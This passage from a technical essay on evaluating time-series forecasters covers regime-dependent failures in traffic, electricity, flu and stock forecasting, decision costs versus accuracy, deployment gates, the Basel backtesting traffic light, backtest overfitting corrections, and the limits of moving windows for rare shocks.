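Now multiply every reading by a positive number $a$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\,m(x)+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\,s(x)$, so the network's input is

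$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\,m(x)+b)}{a\,s(x)}=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)},$$

exactly as before. The network's output is therefore also the same, and reversing the scaling gives

$$f(ax+b)=a\,s(x)\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}\right)+a\,m(x)+b=a\,f(x)+b.$$

If $a$ is 1 and the outcomes also rise by $b$, the forecast rises with them and the error doesn't change. But the Wasserstein distance is $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large. If traffic doubles, the absolute error doubles too, but the error as a percentage of traffic stays the same.

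Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. Doubling the input to Chronos-2 exactly doubled its forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM standardises its input slightly differently but has the same property.

The proof holds only if the context and the outcome shift together. If offices close the day after the forecast origin, the context is still at the old level and the whole drop in demand becomes forecast error. The proof also doesn't cover changes in the daily pattern. If the rush hour moved from 8 a.m. to noon, the same readings would occur in a different order and the distance would be zero, but a forecaster that predicted the old pattern would fail.

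These distances ignore the order of readings, which may be their more serious weakness. Bishi and colleagues also calculated them on standardised windows, which removes the level, as the models do. Larger distances still didn't go with larger increases in error (rank correlation −0.56). Standardising should have helped if the level were the only problem. But nine comparisons are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

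### Attempts to repair the weekend failure

Before training an adapter for Chronos-2, Bishi and colleagues registered a prediction that it would cut the weekend increase in error by at least 10%. The adapter adds a few weights to the frozen model and adjusts them on each context window, without using future outcomes. They trained it on weekday data, where it reduced the validation loss by 13%. On weekends, it raised the absolute error from 26.14 to 27.80.

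Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in finance in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*. They trained networks on prices up to 2016 to predict whether the next day's price would rise or fall, and tested them on 2020 to 2025. One method used recent data, without outcomes, to adjust the scale and offset of the networks' normalisation layers. It significantly increased the loss on two funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100. This may be because part of its objective rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right. Simply recalculating the layers' means and variances from recent data significantly reduced the loss on both funds.

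In San Diego, training on weekends helped. Graph WaveNet, a network that also uses the connections between sensors, had a weekend error of 29.27 after training on a sample of weekdays and 15.35 after training on a sample of the same size that included weekends. Training on weekends alone gave 15.60, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

For users who can't retrain a model, Bishi and colleagues built a router that selects a forecaster by the day of the week. Based on validation data, it uses Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, so its weekend error is that of the historical average, 21.57. Over the full test its error was 20.46, lower than Chronos-2 alone at 21.70 but higher than a fully trained Graph WaveNet at 18.50. Selecting the forecasters requires past outcomes from each regime, and the router works because the day of the week is known in advance.

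### Traffic at the edge of congestion

The start of a traffic jam is harder to anticipate. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three older foundation models on the Los Angeles and Bay Area speeds, using sensors that often record congestion. They classified each forecast by the actual speeds during the forecast period: free flow if all were above 55 mph, congestion if all were below 25 mph, and transition otherwise. The table gives average errors in mph for forecasts up to an hour ahead.

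| Forecaster | Los Angeles, all | Los Angeles, transitions | Bay Area, all | Bay Area, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 5.77 | 9.83 | 3.07 | 11.04 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 6.20 | 9.99 | 3.04 | 11.11 |
| Moirai | 5.84 | 9.72 | 3.09 | 11.33 |
| Historical lookup | 12.90 | 9.47 | 3.11 | 11.05 |

The lookup draws from the speeds that followed similar past readings at the same sensor. In the Bay Area, errors averaged about 3 mph overall but about 11 mph in transitions. Transitions can't have made up more than about 28% of those forecasts, because at that share their errors alone would account for the whole average.

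A better point forecast might not help much. If traffic is equally likely to keep moving at 65 mph or slow to 15 mph, every forecast between those speeds has the same expected absolute error, 25 mph. A forecast that gives both possibilities would help a dispatcher more, but the models' intervals were centred on 30 to 45 mph, speeds that traffic passes through but rarely stays at.

As a result, the intervals missed the outcome too often. A 90% interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time, but in Bay Area transitions Chronos-Bolt's intervals contained it only 54.9% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the lookup's. Widening Chronos-Bolt's intervals after recent misses raised coverage only to 56.1%. Wang and colleagues then replaced some of the model's simulated outcomes with past speeds from the same sensor, which raised coverage to 71.2%. Across the models, this method made intervals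 roughly 50 to 80% wider.

Because the transition label depends on the outcome, these results probably make the models look worse than they would under a label that an operator could use. A router could use the current speed and the time of day instead, but it would also select many hours in which traffic kept flowing.

### Electricity demand in lockdown

The French lockdown test by Obst and colleagues also shows how quickly different methods recovered. The table gives their average percentage errors. Three methods have no figure for the period before the lockdown, either because they were first used when it began or because, like the filter with a break, they were identical to another method until then.

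| Method | 1 Sept to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Filter with a break at lockdown | | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Frozen model fine-tuned on lockdown data | | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Model adjusted with Italian data | | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Weighted combination | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

By the last period, the combination was almost as accurate as before the lockdown. Some of this recovery was not due to adaptation, since the frozen model's error also fell. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports that French demand returned almost to its earlier level once restrictions ended. Comparing the methods within the same period is therefore a fair way to measure what adaptation achieved. In the last period, the combination's error was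 about half the frozen model's.

Italy had gone into lockdown a week before France, so Obst and colleagues transferred the changes in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days, this reduced the root mean squared error from 3,005 to 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the filter with a break. Italian demand then recovered sooner than French demand, and by the last period the forecasts with transferred adjustments had about twice the error of the frozen model's.

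The combination gives more weight to methods that have recently done well. One of its methods treated every day as a Saturday and had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the frozen model. Including it still cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it predicted too little demand when most of the others predicted too much.

In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested day-ahead forecasts for New York City before 21 March 2020 and from then until the end of June, and found that updating the models didn't help.

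| Model | Before | Lockdown | Lockdown, updated | Lockdown, with mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.10% | 8.63% | 8.73% | 5.25% |
| Random forest | 2.84% | 8.20% | 8.20% | 6.15% |
| Support vector machine | 4.54% | 10.79% | 10.69% | 6.84% |

The updated models were fine-tuned on new observations, apparently from only the two weeks between the city's emergency order and 21 March, whereas the French filter kept learning throughout the lockdown. The mobility correction used the previous day's mobile-phone data on people's movements and a simple linear model of the recent errors. It gave the forecasters information about the cause of the change that the usual inputs of weather, calendar and past demand didn't contain.

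### Flu out of season

Epidemic models can also depend on conditions that usually occur together. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches to estimate flu-like illness in the United States about two weeks before official figures came out. Its developers fitted it mainly to winter flu, and many searches rise in winter whether or not people are ill. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the model's estimates were far too low. Google revised the model, but its estimates reached about twice the official level in the winter of 2012 to 2013.

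David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that official figures three weeks old were a better guide to current flu levels. The earlier swine flu failure was hard to anticipate from winter data. But the overestimation lasted two years while official figures kept arriving, so anyone who tracked the sign of the errors over a few months could have noticed it.

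### When the more accurate forecast costs more

All these results measure error, but an operator pays for decisions. The decision loss of a forecast is the cost of the action taken because of it, given what then happened. Suppose that a grid operator schedules exactly as much power as the forecast says, and that each megawatt-hour of shortage costs 5 while each one of surplus costs 1. For a forecast $\hat y$ and actual demand $y$, the decision loss is

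$$C(\hat y,y)=5\max(y-\hat y,0)+\max(\hat y-y,0).$$

Let demand be 75, 85, 95, 105, 115 or 125 MWh, each equally likely.

| Forecast (MWh) | Average absolute error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0 | 45 |
| 110 | 16.7 | 30 |
| 115 | 18.3 | 25 |
| 125 | 25.0 | 25 |

The forecast of 100 has the lowest error but the highest cost. Scheduling one more unit costs 1 if demand turns out lower and saves 5 if it turns out higher. Expected cost is therefore lowest when the probability $F$ that demand falls below the schedule satisfies $F=5(1-F)$, which gives $F=5/6$. The operator needs the value that demand stays below five times out of six, whereas the median minimizes expected absolute error.

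An operator with a good record of past errors can add this margin to any forecaster's output, and a more accurate forecaster will then usually lead to lower costs too. But the margin is right only while errors follow the same pattern as in the record. In a lockdown, for example, when forecasts are already too high, the margin adds to the surplus.

The direction of a regime's errors can therefore matter more than their size. In the made-up year from the beginning, forecaster A's April error was 4.8% and B's was 2.0%. If offices closed and A always predicted too much, its April errors would cost 4.8 for every 100 MWh of demand. If B's errors were evenly split between shortage and surplus, they would cost 6, with 5 for the 1 MWh of shortage and 1 for the 1 MWh of surplus. A would then be cheaper even in its worst month. If A had instead predicted too little by the same amount, its errors would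 cost 24.

In finance, the decision depends on how a forecast ranks the available investments. Chang and Lyu (2026), in *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit*, tested eight kinds of model on four groups of 50 US stocks in each year from 2022 to 2024. The trading rule was to buy the ten stocks with the highest predicted next-day returns and bet against the ten with the lowest, but only when the top ten predictions were all positive and the bottom ten all negative. Each trade cost half the gap between buying and selling prices. Accuracy here is the correlation between predicted and actual returns.

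| Model | Accuracy | Average yearly return after costs |
|---|---|---|
| EXAMM (small evolved networks) | 0.0106 | +11.02% |
| PatchTST | 0.0069 | −1.55% |
| DLinear | 0.0067 | +2.75% |
| iTransformer | 0.0046 | −0.29% |
| LSTM | 0.0035 | −5.62% |
| TimeMixer | 0.0032 | +4.09% |
| Buying and holding the stocks | | +2.64% |

PatchTST was the second most accurate model but lost money, while TimeMixer was less than half as accurate and made a profit. Accuracy was measured by a correlation across all 50 stocks, but the rule trades only the 20 ranked highest or lowest, so a model earns nothing from ranking the middle 30 correctly. Models also differ in how often their predictions trigger a trade, and so in their trading costs. These costs reduced EXAMM's yearly return relative to the market by 0.44 percentage points, and the LSTM's by more than 4.5.

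The reversal between PatchTST and TimeMixer might still be due to luck. TimeMixer earned more in only five of the 12 combinations of group and year, and its average lead of 5.6 percentage points is smaller than the standard error, which is about 6.4 if the 12 results are independent. After allowing for market movements and short-term price reversals, Chang and Lyu found that only EXAMM's return differed significantly from zero. They also chose stocks that had survived for at least 20 years, which probably inflates the returns. The study shows clearly how a model can forecast more accurately without earning more, but it's weak evidence about which of these models would make money.

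### What a tester could have found in advance

A tester could have found San Diego's Saturday problem before using the models, because any long record contains dozens of Saturdays. The spread in average error across seven-day moving windows would probably not have revealed it, since every window contains exactly one Saturday, which raises all the averages by about the same amount. One-day windows would show the problem, as would grouping the errors by day of the week.

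Traffic transitions are common on congested roads, so most long test windows contain some, but the average score hides how well a model performs during them. If past data show that the model's prediction intervals are too narrow in transitions, the operator can widen them, but still won't know which evening the traffic will slow down.

No window that ended before March 2020 could have shown the error that followed the lockdown. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, make the same criticism of current benchmarks, citing the lockdowns and the 2021 Texas winter storm. Public holidays were probably the closest precedent in the French record, but they last a day or two and people know about them in advance. The errors were obvious within days of the lockdown starting, but much less so in the nine-month average.

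If the stored table contains only errors, no window will show differences between error and cost. The tester can add a column for the cost of the decision that each forecast led to. The loss differential then becomes a difference in cost, and the fluctuation test or a comparison by regime can show when decisions based on one forecaster start to cost less than those based on the other.

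## Whether spread should decide deployment

Someone with a full table of window results still has to decide whether to use the model. A deployment gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for making that decision:

$$\text{use the model if}\quad T(\bar L_1,\ldots,\bar L_N)\le c.$$

Here $\bar L_w$ is the average loss in test window $w$, $T$ is a statistic of the $N$ results, such as their standard deviation, and $c$ is the limit. The rule also needs a fallback, the older model or simple method that takes over when the model fails.

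A release gate applies once, before the model goes into use, and all its windows come from the past. A running gate applies repeatedly during use, using the latest results, and can withdraw the model or let it return. The French load model, with its error of 1.39%, would have passed any reasonable release gate in February 2020, and only a running gate could have stopped it in March.

### The case for a limit

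A model can perform well on average and still do harm in one regime, so it makes sense to require more than a good average. It also helps to write the requirement down before the results arrive. By then, a team may have worked on the model for a year and promised it to a customer, and can easily dismiss a bad window as a fluke. The team can still override a written limit, but has to do so openly.

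In finance, some researchers build this concern into training. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2026), in *DeePM*, warn that a trading strategy chosen for its performance over the whole record can look strong even though its losses fall in a few windows. They trained their model, which trades 50 futures and currency contracts, on a mixture of overall performance and performance in the worst windows. The worst-window part can dominate this mixture. In their illustration with simulated returns, 85% from a normal regime and 15% from a crisis, the plain average is +0.55, but reweighting towards the worst outcomes lowers it to −4.37.

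Unlike that objective, which penalises bad windows, a limit on spread penalises any difference in performance between good and bad windows. A model can therefore exceed the limit because it forecasts unusually well in calm conditions.

### A better model that fails

Suppose conditions are calm 80% of the time and disturbed 20%. A new model has a loss of 0.6 in calm periods and 1.4 in disturbed ones, and the fallback has losses of 0.9 and 1.5. Each window falls within one regime, and there is no noise. The model's average loss is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.76, against 1.02 for the fallback. With two possible values, the standard deviation is the gap between them times $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}$, or 0.4, which gives 0.32 for the model and 0.24 for the fallback.

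A limit of 0.30 on the standard deviation therefore rejects the model and keeps the fallback, although the model is better in both regimes. Dividing the standard deviation by the average loss doesn't help, because the ratio is 0.42 for the model and 0.24 for the fallback. The developers could even meet the limit by making the model worse. Raising its loss in the calm regime from 0.6 to 0.8 would lower its standard deviation to 0.24.

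The table compares three gates and adds two more made-up candidates. The paired gate requires a model to do at least as well as the fallback in each regime.

| Candidate | Calm | Disturbed | Average | Spread ≤ 0.30 | Worst regime ≤ 1.5 | Paired, by regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.02 | pass (0.24) | pass | |
| New model | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.76 | fail (0.32) | pass | pass |
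| Sluggish model | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.24 | pass (0.08) | pass | fail |
| Erratic model | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.76 | fail (0.52) | fail | fail |

The sluggish model passes the limits on spread and on the worst regime, yet replacing the fallback with it would raise the average loss by a fifth. Someone must also choose the worst-regime limit without knowing how hard the disturbed periods are. A limit of 1.3 would reject every candidate, including the fallback, leaving no model to make the forecast. The paired gate avoids this problem because the fallback's loss shows how hard each regime is.

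The paired gate has to be applied to each regime separately, because the erratic model and the new model have the same average loss. It is harder to decide whether the erratic model's failure in disturbed periods should rule it out. If the loss reflects the real harm of errors, the erratic model still does less harm than the fallback over a year. If the operator can also recognise disturbed periods in advance, using the erratic model in calm periods and the fallback in disturbed ones gives an average loss of 0.70, lower than any of the four candidates achieves alone.

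Some users care about variation itself, such as a firm that has to hold cash against its worst month. But the cash it needs depends on how high the losses go, so a limit on a high quantile would suit it better than one on the standard deviation. A wide spread is a good reason to look up the dates of the bad windows, but it doesn't justify rejecting a model until someone has checked how the fallback did on the same dates.

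### How noise affects a paired gate

The new model's lead in disturbed periods is only 0.1, which noise could hide in a real record. Suppose the paired differences have a long-run variance of 0.69, as in the 1,000-day example, and that the disturbed days come in long spells. With 200 such days, the standard error of the average difference is $\sqrt{0.69/200}$, or 0.059. With 50 days it is 0.117.

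The gate's designer has to decide how much evidence to require before releasing the new model. A lenient gate releases the model if its observed loss in disturbed periods is no higher than the fallback's. A strict gate releases it only if that loss is significantly lower than the fallback's in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows how often each gate would wrongly reject the new model.

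| Disturbed days in the record | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4% | 48% |
| 50 | 20% | 79% |

The strict gate rejects a better model about half the time, even with 200 days of evidence. With 50 days, the lenient gate has a 20% chance of releasing a model that is worse than the fallback by 0.1. A common compromise is to reject a model only if it appears worse than the fallback by more than some margin, say 0.1. With 50 days, this lowers the better model's rejection rate to about 4%, but a model that really is worse by 0.1 then passes half the time.

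### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors have used a decision rule with published error rates since the 1990s. A bank may use its own model to forecast each day the loss that its trading book should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* counts exceptions over 12 months, or 250 trading days, and sorts the bank into a green, amber or red zone. The zone determines a multiplier on the capital the bank must hold.

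If days are independent, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. For a model with a daily exception probability $p$, the chance of landing in the green zone is

$$P(X\le 4)=\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}p^k(1-p)^{250-k}.$$

This gives 89.2% for a correct model ($p=0.01$) and 43.9% for a model with twice as many exceptions as permitted. The other figures in the table follow from probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

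| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Correct model | Twice the exceptions | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions stays in it about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If supervisors rejected models at seven exceptions, they would reject a correct one 1.4% of the time, but they would accept the model with twice the permitted rate 76.4% of the time. The Committee decided against a single threshold for this reason. In the amber zone, the bank keeps its model and holds more capital, and the supervisor can ask for more information before going further. In the red zone, the multiplier rises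 automatically, and the supervisor may forbid the model.

Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's limit covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses are normally distributed, the true 99% limit is about 13% higher than the model's, so the penalty raises the multiplier by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee notes that losses with fatter tails may need a larger increase.

Some details of the bank rules would suit other forecasters. A day with a missing forecast or result counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. Banks must explain every exception. They count exceptions twice, once with actual trading results and once with the results they would have had if the previous day's positions had stayed unchanged, and the larger count applies. A drawback is that the count ignores the size of the miss, so a loss that exceeds the forecast by one euro counts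 the same as a loss ten times the forecast.

The error rates are less informative about regimes than they seem. A model might have an exception probability of 0.5% in calm periods and 3% in disturbed ones. If disturbed periods make up 20% of the time, its overall rate is exactly 1%. Its chance of leaving the green zone is about 1% in a calm year but 87% in a year that is disturbed throughout. Several green years in a row are therefore weak evidence about how the model will perform in the next disturbed year.

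A longer record lowers both kinds of error. With 1,000 days and the Committee's method of setting the boundary, the amber zone would start at 15 exceptions. A correct model would reach that boundary about 8% of the time, and one that produces exceptions at twice the expected rate would stay below it about 10% of the time. But a test that uses four years of data is slow to detect that a model has deteriorated.

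A single trading desk has to switch from its own risk model to a standard formula for calculating capital if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The first limit is generous, because a desk with exceptions five times as often as the 99% level implies would stay within it 52% of the time. Desks also have to pass a test of how well the risk model reproduces their daily profits and losses. A desk is disqualified if the rank correlation between the model's figures and its own is below 0.70. To return, it needs a correlation above 0.80, a close match between the distributions of the two sets of figures, and a year of acceptable exception counts. The gap between 0.70 and 0.80 keeps a borderline desk from switching between the model and the formula every quarter.

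The Committee's test also helps decide whether a model can be deployed, since a bank has to submit a one-year backtest before its supervisor approves the model. The current text has an effective date of 1 January 2023, but it binds banks only where national authorities have adopted it. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes implementation of the wider package as fragmented across the EU, the UK and the US.

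### Current guidance and the EU AI Act

Outside this one use, supervisors mostly leave the limits to the banks. In April 2026 three US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks compare a model's output with real outcomes and consider recalibrating or redeveloping the model when its errors persistently exceed the bank's own performance thresholds. It sets no thresholds itself. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

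The guidance calls for validation before a model's first use in most cases. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, it suggests that the bank limit its use of the model or monitor it more closely. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning review by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to force a change. A written limit is of little use if nobody in the organisation has that influence.

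The guidance covers traditional statistical models and most machine-learning forecasters, but not generative or agentic AI. Banks may be unsure how to classify a pretrained forecaster that simulates future paths. If they treat it as an ordinary vendor model, they should validate it even when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. Newsroom America reported on 4 November 2026 that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, had issued a framework for examiners who review AI in banks. The office described it as a resource for examiners, not new expectations.

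The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a release gate. IBM lists "robustness and accuracy thresholds" among the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the Act gives no numbers. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Before putting their systems on the market, providers must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand to fit the system's purpose.

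These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Many forecasters will never be subject to them. A system used in electricity supply or road traffic is high-risk if it serves as a safety component, which an ordinary demand forecast probably doesn't. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading.

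### A gate on a model's own results

The single-author preprint *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) tested a running gate on a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The test moved forward through 109 folds from February 2016 to February 2025, refitting the model on an expanding history and leaving a gap of at least 90 trading days before each fold. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks averaged 0.072 up to 2023 but 0.010 from 2024, when a rally in AI stocks changed which companies led the market.

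The gate relies mainly on a moving average of the model's recent rank correlations, in which each result's weight halves every 30 days. Smaller terms measure changes in the inputs and disagreement with a second model. When the resulting score falls below 0.2, the strategy sells everything and holds cash.

Sanderink judged such a score by its AUROC, the probability that it is higher on a randomly chosen good day than on a randomly chosen bad one. A good day is one with a positive rank correlation. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. The index behind the gate reached 0.72, and a score based on recent results alone reached almost the same. A gate based on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, reached only 0.449.

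| | Good days | Bad days |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open | 937 | 234 |
| Gate closed | 527 | 520 |

The gate was closed on 47% of days. Good days made up 66% of all days and 80% of the days when the gate was open. The gate excluded 69% of the bad days, but also 36% of the good ones, and the model was still right slightly more often than wrong on the days it was closed. The model's uncertainty estimates for individual stocks could not replace the gate, since their daily averages gave an AUROC of about 0.5.

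The reported AUROC may be inflated, because Sanderink defines a good day by rank correlations that are already known on that day. If that definition is taken literally, the gate partly predicts a result that its own moving average already contains. The VIX comparison also looks doubtful, because the preprint puts the index near the top of its one-year range in the first half of 2023, when it was falling from the higher levels of 2022. If the data are wrong, a volatility gate built on correct data might have done better than 0.449.

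Sanderink also compared the two gates on five crises and three calm periods. The gate based on recent results was right in seven of the eight and the VIX gate in five. Eight episodes are too few to establish a difference of two, and the verdicts depend on how success is scored. In 2018 the model did well and the recent-results gate was closed on 62% of days, but Sanderink counts this as a success because the average score was above 0.2. In 2021 the model did badly and the same gate was closed on 73% of days, which he counts as its one failure.

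The financial results, reported as Sharpe ratios (the average return divided by its standard deviation), are even harder to use. For the recommended strategy, which combines the gate with limits on volatile and uncertain stocks, the abstract gives ratios of 1.877 over the whole record and 0.925 from 2024, but the introduction gives 0.884 and 0.316. In the table of strategies, adding the gate to the plain ranking lowered the ratio from 2.730 to 1.928 over the whole record, and from 1.650 to −0.322 from 2024, the period in which the gate should have helped most. That period has only 14 monthly returns, so each ratio for it has a standard error of about 0.9.

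Sanderink argues that the figures with and without the gate aren't directly comparable, because the gated strategy earns nothing while it waits. But for a trader with no other use for the money, those missed earnings are the cost of the gate. The strategy might also have been using the wrong measure. Its score depends on the ranking of all the stocks, but it trades only the top ten and the bottom ten, which can make money even when the ranking as a whole is hardly better than chance.

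### Tuning on the gate's windows

Developers can also defeat a gate by backtest overfitting, which means testing many versions of a model on the same windows and submitting the one that passes. Suppose 50 versions are all exactly as accurate as the fallback. Over the 1,000-day record, the average paired difference has a standard error of 0.026. Each version has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. If their results are independent, at least one passes 92% of the time, and the best one appears to beat the fallback by about 0.06. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller. Developers can overfit this way without bad faith, for example by changing an input after a poor April and running the test again.

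The same goes for a model trained with the objective of Wood and colleagues. Training has already improved the model's performance on the worst windows in its training history, so only later windows can show whether the improvement lasts.

Halbert White proposed a correction in 2000, in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*. Let $d_{k,t}$ be the fallback's loss minus the loss of version $k$ on day $t$, so that positive values favour the version. The null hypothesis is that no version is truly better than the fallback. The test has four steps:

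1. Average the differences for each version over the $n$ days, and calculate $V=\max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$.
2. Resample blocks of days, using the same days for every version, and calculate new averages $\bar d_k^{*}$.
3. Calculate $V^{*}=\max_k\sqrt{n}\,(\bar d_k^{*}-\bar d_k)$, which shows how large the best result can be by luck alone.
4. Repeat the resampling many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which $V^{*}$ is at least as large as $V$.

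White's reality check resamples the same days for every version of a forecaster, which preserves the correlations between their results. Testing fifty nearly identical versions therefore raises the threshold for significance only slightly above that for one, whereas dividing the significance level by 50 would correct for them as if they were unrelated. The test must include every version that anyone tried, even those that were abandoned. It also loses power when many of the versions are poor and have erratic results, a weakness that Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability reduced in 2005.

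David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu suggested measuring how well the selection process works. They divide the record into blocks, pick the version that does best on half of them and look up its rank on the other half. They repeat this for every way of halving the blocks and report how often the chosen version ranks below the median on the half not used to choose it. If this happens about half the time, the choice is no better than a random draw. The method requires the stored results of all the versions but no further training.

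A simpler protection is to reserve the last part of the record and use it once, after freezing the model and the limit. Sanderink tuned everything on data up to 2023 and kept the months from 2024 for a single final evaluation, but compared several strategies on those months and, after a criticism, reran part of the analysis with a different noise estimate. The rerun hardly changed the results, but a period used to choose between strategies is no longer fully reserved.

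Lee was stricter in the study of stock-return regimes, fixing the expanded analysis before evaluating any forecasts for January 2025 to August 2026. A later check reused simulations Lee had already seen, and Lee stated that it was not fresh confirmation. Because the returns are public, Lee still couldn't rule out outside exposure to those months.

Lee's simulations also show that counting fewer comparisons doesn't always restore a test's power. In three scenarios with a real advantage, Lee's main method never detected it in 300 runs, whether it allowed for 2,400 comparisons or only the 33 that Lee actually made. In either case, the record was too short and noisy for the method to detect the advantage.

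A reserved period has to be recent to be useful, and it is often short and may contain only one regime. If a model fails on it and the developers revise the model, they need new data for the next attempt, which can take a year to arrive. An organisation that can't wait could limit the number of attempts and have someone outside the team keep the results and tell the developers only whether the model passed. The developers still learn something about the reserved period from each pass or fail, so this protection weakens with each attempt.

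### Delay and the cost of switching off

A running gate relies on outcomes, which arrive late. In Sanderink's test, predictions can be scored only after 20 trading days. In March 2024 the ranker's correlation was already −0.112, but the index behind the gate was 0.495, a normal value. The gate closed in April, and its score was close to zero by May. Measures that need only the model's inputs could react sooner. But adding the input and disagreement terms raised Sanderink's AUROC by only 0.006, and in the Californian traffic data the distance between inputs did not predict errors either.

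The Basel test is slower. If a correct model suddenly starts producing three times as many exceptions, the expected count over the last 250 days rises from 2.5 by 0.02 a day. It reaches five, the start of the amber zone, after 125 trading days, or about six months. A shorter window would react faster but produce more false alarms.

False alarms also accumulate when a gate keeps running. A correct model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in one year, and a 68% chance of doing so at least once over ten separate years. A limit that suits a release gate is therefore usually too tight for a running gate, unless the response to a breach is mild, as it is in the amber zone.

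How much a false alarm costs depends on the fallback. Suppose an operator uses the erratic model from the earlier table, with losses of 0.5 and 1.8, and a gate switches to the fallback, with losses of 0.9 and 1.5. Each correct switch in a disturbed period saves 0.3, and each needless one in a calm period costs 0.4. Let $h$ be the share of disturbed time in which the gate switches, and $f$ the share of calm time. The gate is worth having if

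$$0.2\times0.3\,h>0.8\times0.4\,f,\qquad\text{or}\qquad f<0.19\,h.$$

A gate with the same rates as Sanderink's, with $h$ at 69% and $f$ at 36%, would raise the average loss from 0.76 to 0.83. A gate can catch more than two thirds of the bad periods and still raise the loss, because calm periods are four times as common and the fallback is much worse than the learned forecaster in them. To break even, the gate could switch needlessly in at most 13% of calm time.

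A trader who stops using a forecast can hold cash, but a grid operator has to schedule some amount of power every day, so switching off one forecast means relying on another. In the first month of the French lockdown, an operator who switched to a fallback that treated every day as a Saturday would have lost accuracy.

After switching to a fallback, the operator should keep running the rejected model in the background and storing its forecasts. Without them, a gate based on recent performance has no new evidence for switching back. The stored forecasts also show whether the fallback did better while it was in use.

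## Why moving windows miss rare extreme events

A tail event is an outcome so rare that the available history contains few or no instances of it. Suppose that a shock as disruptive as the 2020 lockdown has a 5% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years. The probability that five years of data contain no such shock is

$$(1-0.05)^5=0.77.$$

Five years of daily data yield 356 windows of 50 days with a stride of 5, or nearly 1,800 with a stride of 1. Either way, there is a 77% chance that no window contains a shock, because all the windows come from the same five years.

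Ten years without a shock are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. If the yearly probability is $p$, the chance of ten event-free years is $(1-p)^{10}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/10}=0.26.$$

The record is therefore compatible with a shock about every four years. The tester would need 59 event-free years to bring the limit down to 5%. Few companies have records that long, and electricity demand from 59 years ago would be a poor guide to demand today.

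Testing on more series helps only if they experience separate events. One hundred towns observed for five years make 500 town-years, and if each town had an independent 5% risk per year, the tester could expect about 25 events. But a national lockdown closes offices in every town in the same week, so for that kind of shock the tester has only five years of evidence.

### One event counted ten times

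If the record does contain a tail event, overlapping windows make it look like several. In the 1,000-day example with 191 windows, each day falls in ten windows, except near the start and end of the record. If the loss is 51 on one day and 1 on all the others, the average loss doubles from 1 to 2 in ten windows, and a report might state that the model failed in 5% of the windows.

That percentage depends mostly on the length of the windows. With 100-day windows and the same stride, the bad day would fall in 20 of 181 windows, or 11%, although the average in each of those 20 would rise by only half as much. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often such days happen.

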